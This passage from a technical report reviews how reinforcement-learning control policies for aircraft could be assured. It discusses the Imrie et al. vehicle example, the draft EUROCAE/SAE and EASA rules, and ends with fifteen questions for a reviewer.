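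The model's results agree closely with the ordinary tests, but they are less independent of run counting than they seem. Energy falls by one unit per step, so the energy level shows which step a run has reached. If the team estimated the transitions separately for each energy level, the model must reproduce the raw results of the 5,000 runs. Suppose 1,000 runs are in one state at step 50, and 30 of them reach the goal at step 51. The model gives the state a probability of 1,000/5,000 and the transition a probability of 30/1,000. Their product is 30/5,000, the share of all runs that took this route.

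The 60.4 per cent is then best treated as another test result. With 5,000 runs, it gives a probability of about 72 per cent that the requirement holds, still far below 95 per cent.

Imrie and colleagues suggest that a formal model might also reveal, for example, that the policy tends to drive close to objects on certain routes. The simplification matters for such questions because the state contains neither heading nor speed. A vehicle driving towards the obstacle and one driving away from it can therefore be in the same state, although the first is in much more danger.

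#### Errors on paper, and the decision

A reviewer would also have to ask about several inconsistencies. A rate of 7.56 per cent in 1,000 runs would mean 75.6 collisions, which isn't a whole number. The printed reward subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. The labels for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped between the model definition and the properties that PRISM checks, so taken literally, those properties require the vehicle to collide at least 60 per cent of the time. The results suggest that the software was right and only the paper is wrong, but in a real assurance case the team would have to show this.

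Imrie and colleagues did not approve the vehicle. After the tests near the obstacle, they recommended returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans, and they describe deployment only as the stage that would follow if a later policy passed. The time the vehicle spent in unsafe zones justifies this decision, even though the success rate doesn't. The decision came from a test that the developers had not planned themselves, which is a good argument for a separate verification team.

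Imrie and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is reasonable for an example that exists only in simulation. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, and the argument will then need evidence that the simulator is accurate.

### Where aviation rules stand

An aircraft maker also needs a regulator to accept its argument, and aviation has no finished rules for reinforcement learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the main industry standard in preparation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the committee's slides for a meeting with the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's work programme lists the standard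 as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue covers only supervised learning and models that don't adapt in service, and it goes no higher than assurance level C. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Steering an aircraft in flight would often be at level A or B, while the level for taxiing depends on the hazard assessment. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and its gap analysis is due in June 2027.

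#### Reasons for the limits

According to the committee's slides, the main reason for allowing only supervised offline learning is caution about a new technology, since this restriction limits risk by preventing learning in service and constraining how the model can be integrated.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give similar reasons for EASA's initial limits. There is little operational experience with machine learning in aircraft, there is no accepted way to assure it for the most critical functions, and supervised learning is better understood than the alternatives. The committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

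A frozen policy is as static as the camera network, so excluding it on the grounds of learning in service is too strict. A better reason is that the committee treats safety as performance within accepted error thresholds, and a steering command has no reference value from which to calculate an error. The exclusion is therefore defensible until someone writes objectives for whole runs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, so they have an interest in getting systems approved. Their main worry is that Europe and the United States will set different requirements. Makers would then have to certify everything twice, which could delay systems that improve safety or make them too expensive. Bragg and Habli similarly warned that excessive constraints can reduce overall safety.

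According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has the opposite concern, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. This concern applies even more to reinforcement learning, where a correct process guarantees little. The landing policies that Jiang and Yang tested sometimes became less safe with more training, and only tests of each frozen version revealed the decline.

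However, the FAA's criteria would also need to change. The first criterion is how closely a model's output matches the expected output in the data, but a learned steering policy has no expected output.

The FAA has so far worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, the pilot decides, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. In principle, a company could propose a reinforcement learning policy in the same way without waiting for the standard, though the FAA wants to start with low-criticality functions.

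#### EASA's drafts

EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) don't cover reinforcement learning. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA published the draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what EASA calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Concept papers are guidance and are not legally binding.

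*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, explains EASA's general approach, which is to accept that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and try to keep the uncertainty within managed limits. Since engineers can't trace each output to a written rule, they have to show that it occurred inside the declared operating conditions and that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base were correct, complete and representative. Putting scenarios alongside data is the same kind of change that AMLAS-RL makes in its third stage.

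The draft also proposes, within limits, to lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. This could be fair to a system that prevents more accidents than it causes. But the applicant would have to compare two small accident rates, with and without the system, which usually takes even more data than bounding one of them. If the comparison comes from a simulator, the reduction is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

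### Questions for a reviewer

1. **What exactly is the team asking to use?** The answer should name the versions of the policy, monitor and fallback, the alarm threshold and the computer on board. If any of them differs from the tested version, ask which tests the team repeated.

2. **Can a dangerous run meet the requirement?** Ask for the worst run that passed and the best run that failed. If the team has never looked for them, ask for a hazard analysis of each command.

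3. **Who chose the required probability, and what does it count?** A rate of 99.9 per cent of runs is very different from 99.9 per cent of time steps.

4. **Where do the assumed operating conditions come from?** Ask for the airport's records, and ask who prevents a run when the conditions are outside the limits.

5. **How did the policy do in each condition?** A good average can hide poor results in rain or heavy wind. Ask for the number of runs behind each figure.

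6. **What are the raw counts?** Use the numbers of runs and failures to calculate the confidence again. An estimate just above the limit, such as 60.2 per cent for a 60 per cent requirement, is not enough.

7. **Does each statistic answer the question in the requirement?** An average can't show that every run stayed within a limit.

8. **Were the runs independent?** Check that the simulator drew new random numbers for each run, and that nobody counted time steps as separate cases.

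9. **How many policies did the team try, and who saw the test scenarios?** If the team retrained after a failure, the final test needs new scenarios and a new count.

10. **What supports the simulator?** Ask for the paired real runs, for measurements of the physical quantities that matter most, and for a list of what the simulator leaves out.

11. **Does the argument rely on an uncertainty that a network estimated?** If so, ask for a comparison with complete returns, including runs from states that the policy rarely visits. Agreement within an ensemble is not enough.

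12. **Does any evidence come from an earlier policy?** Ask why it still applies. If the team used weights, ask for the effective sample size. If it added an allowance for the change of policy, ask for the measurements behind it.

13. **What happens after an alarm?** Ask how many failures the fallback prevented, how many it caused, and whether the team tested the return to normal control.

14. **Can someone outside the team repeat the result?** Pick 20 runs at random, including at least one failure if there are any, and have an independent engineer rerun them and apply the requirement.

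15. **What would make the team withdraw its claim?** The answer should be a number, fixed before service begins. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is less than a 1 per cent chance of five or more failures in the first 1,000 runs, so five would be a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. The aircraft also has to record the states and commands that led up to each failure, or there will be little to investigate.
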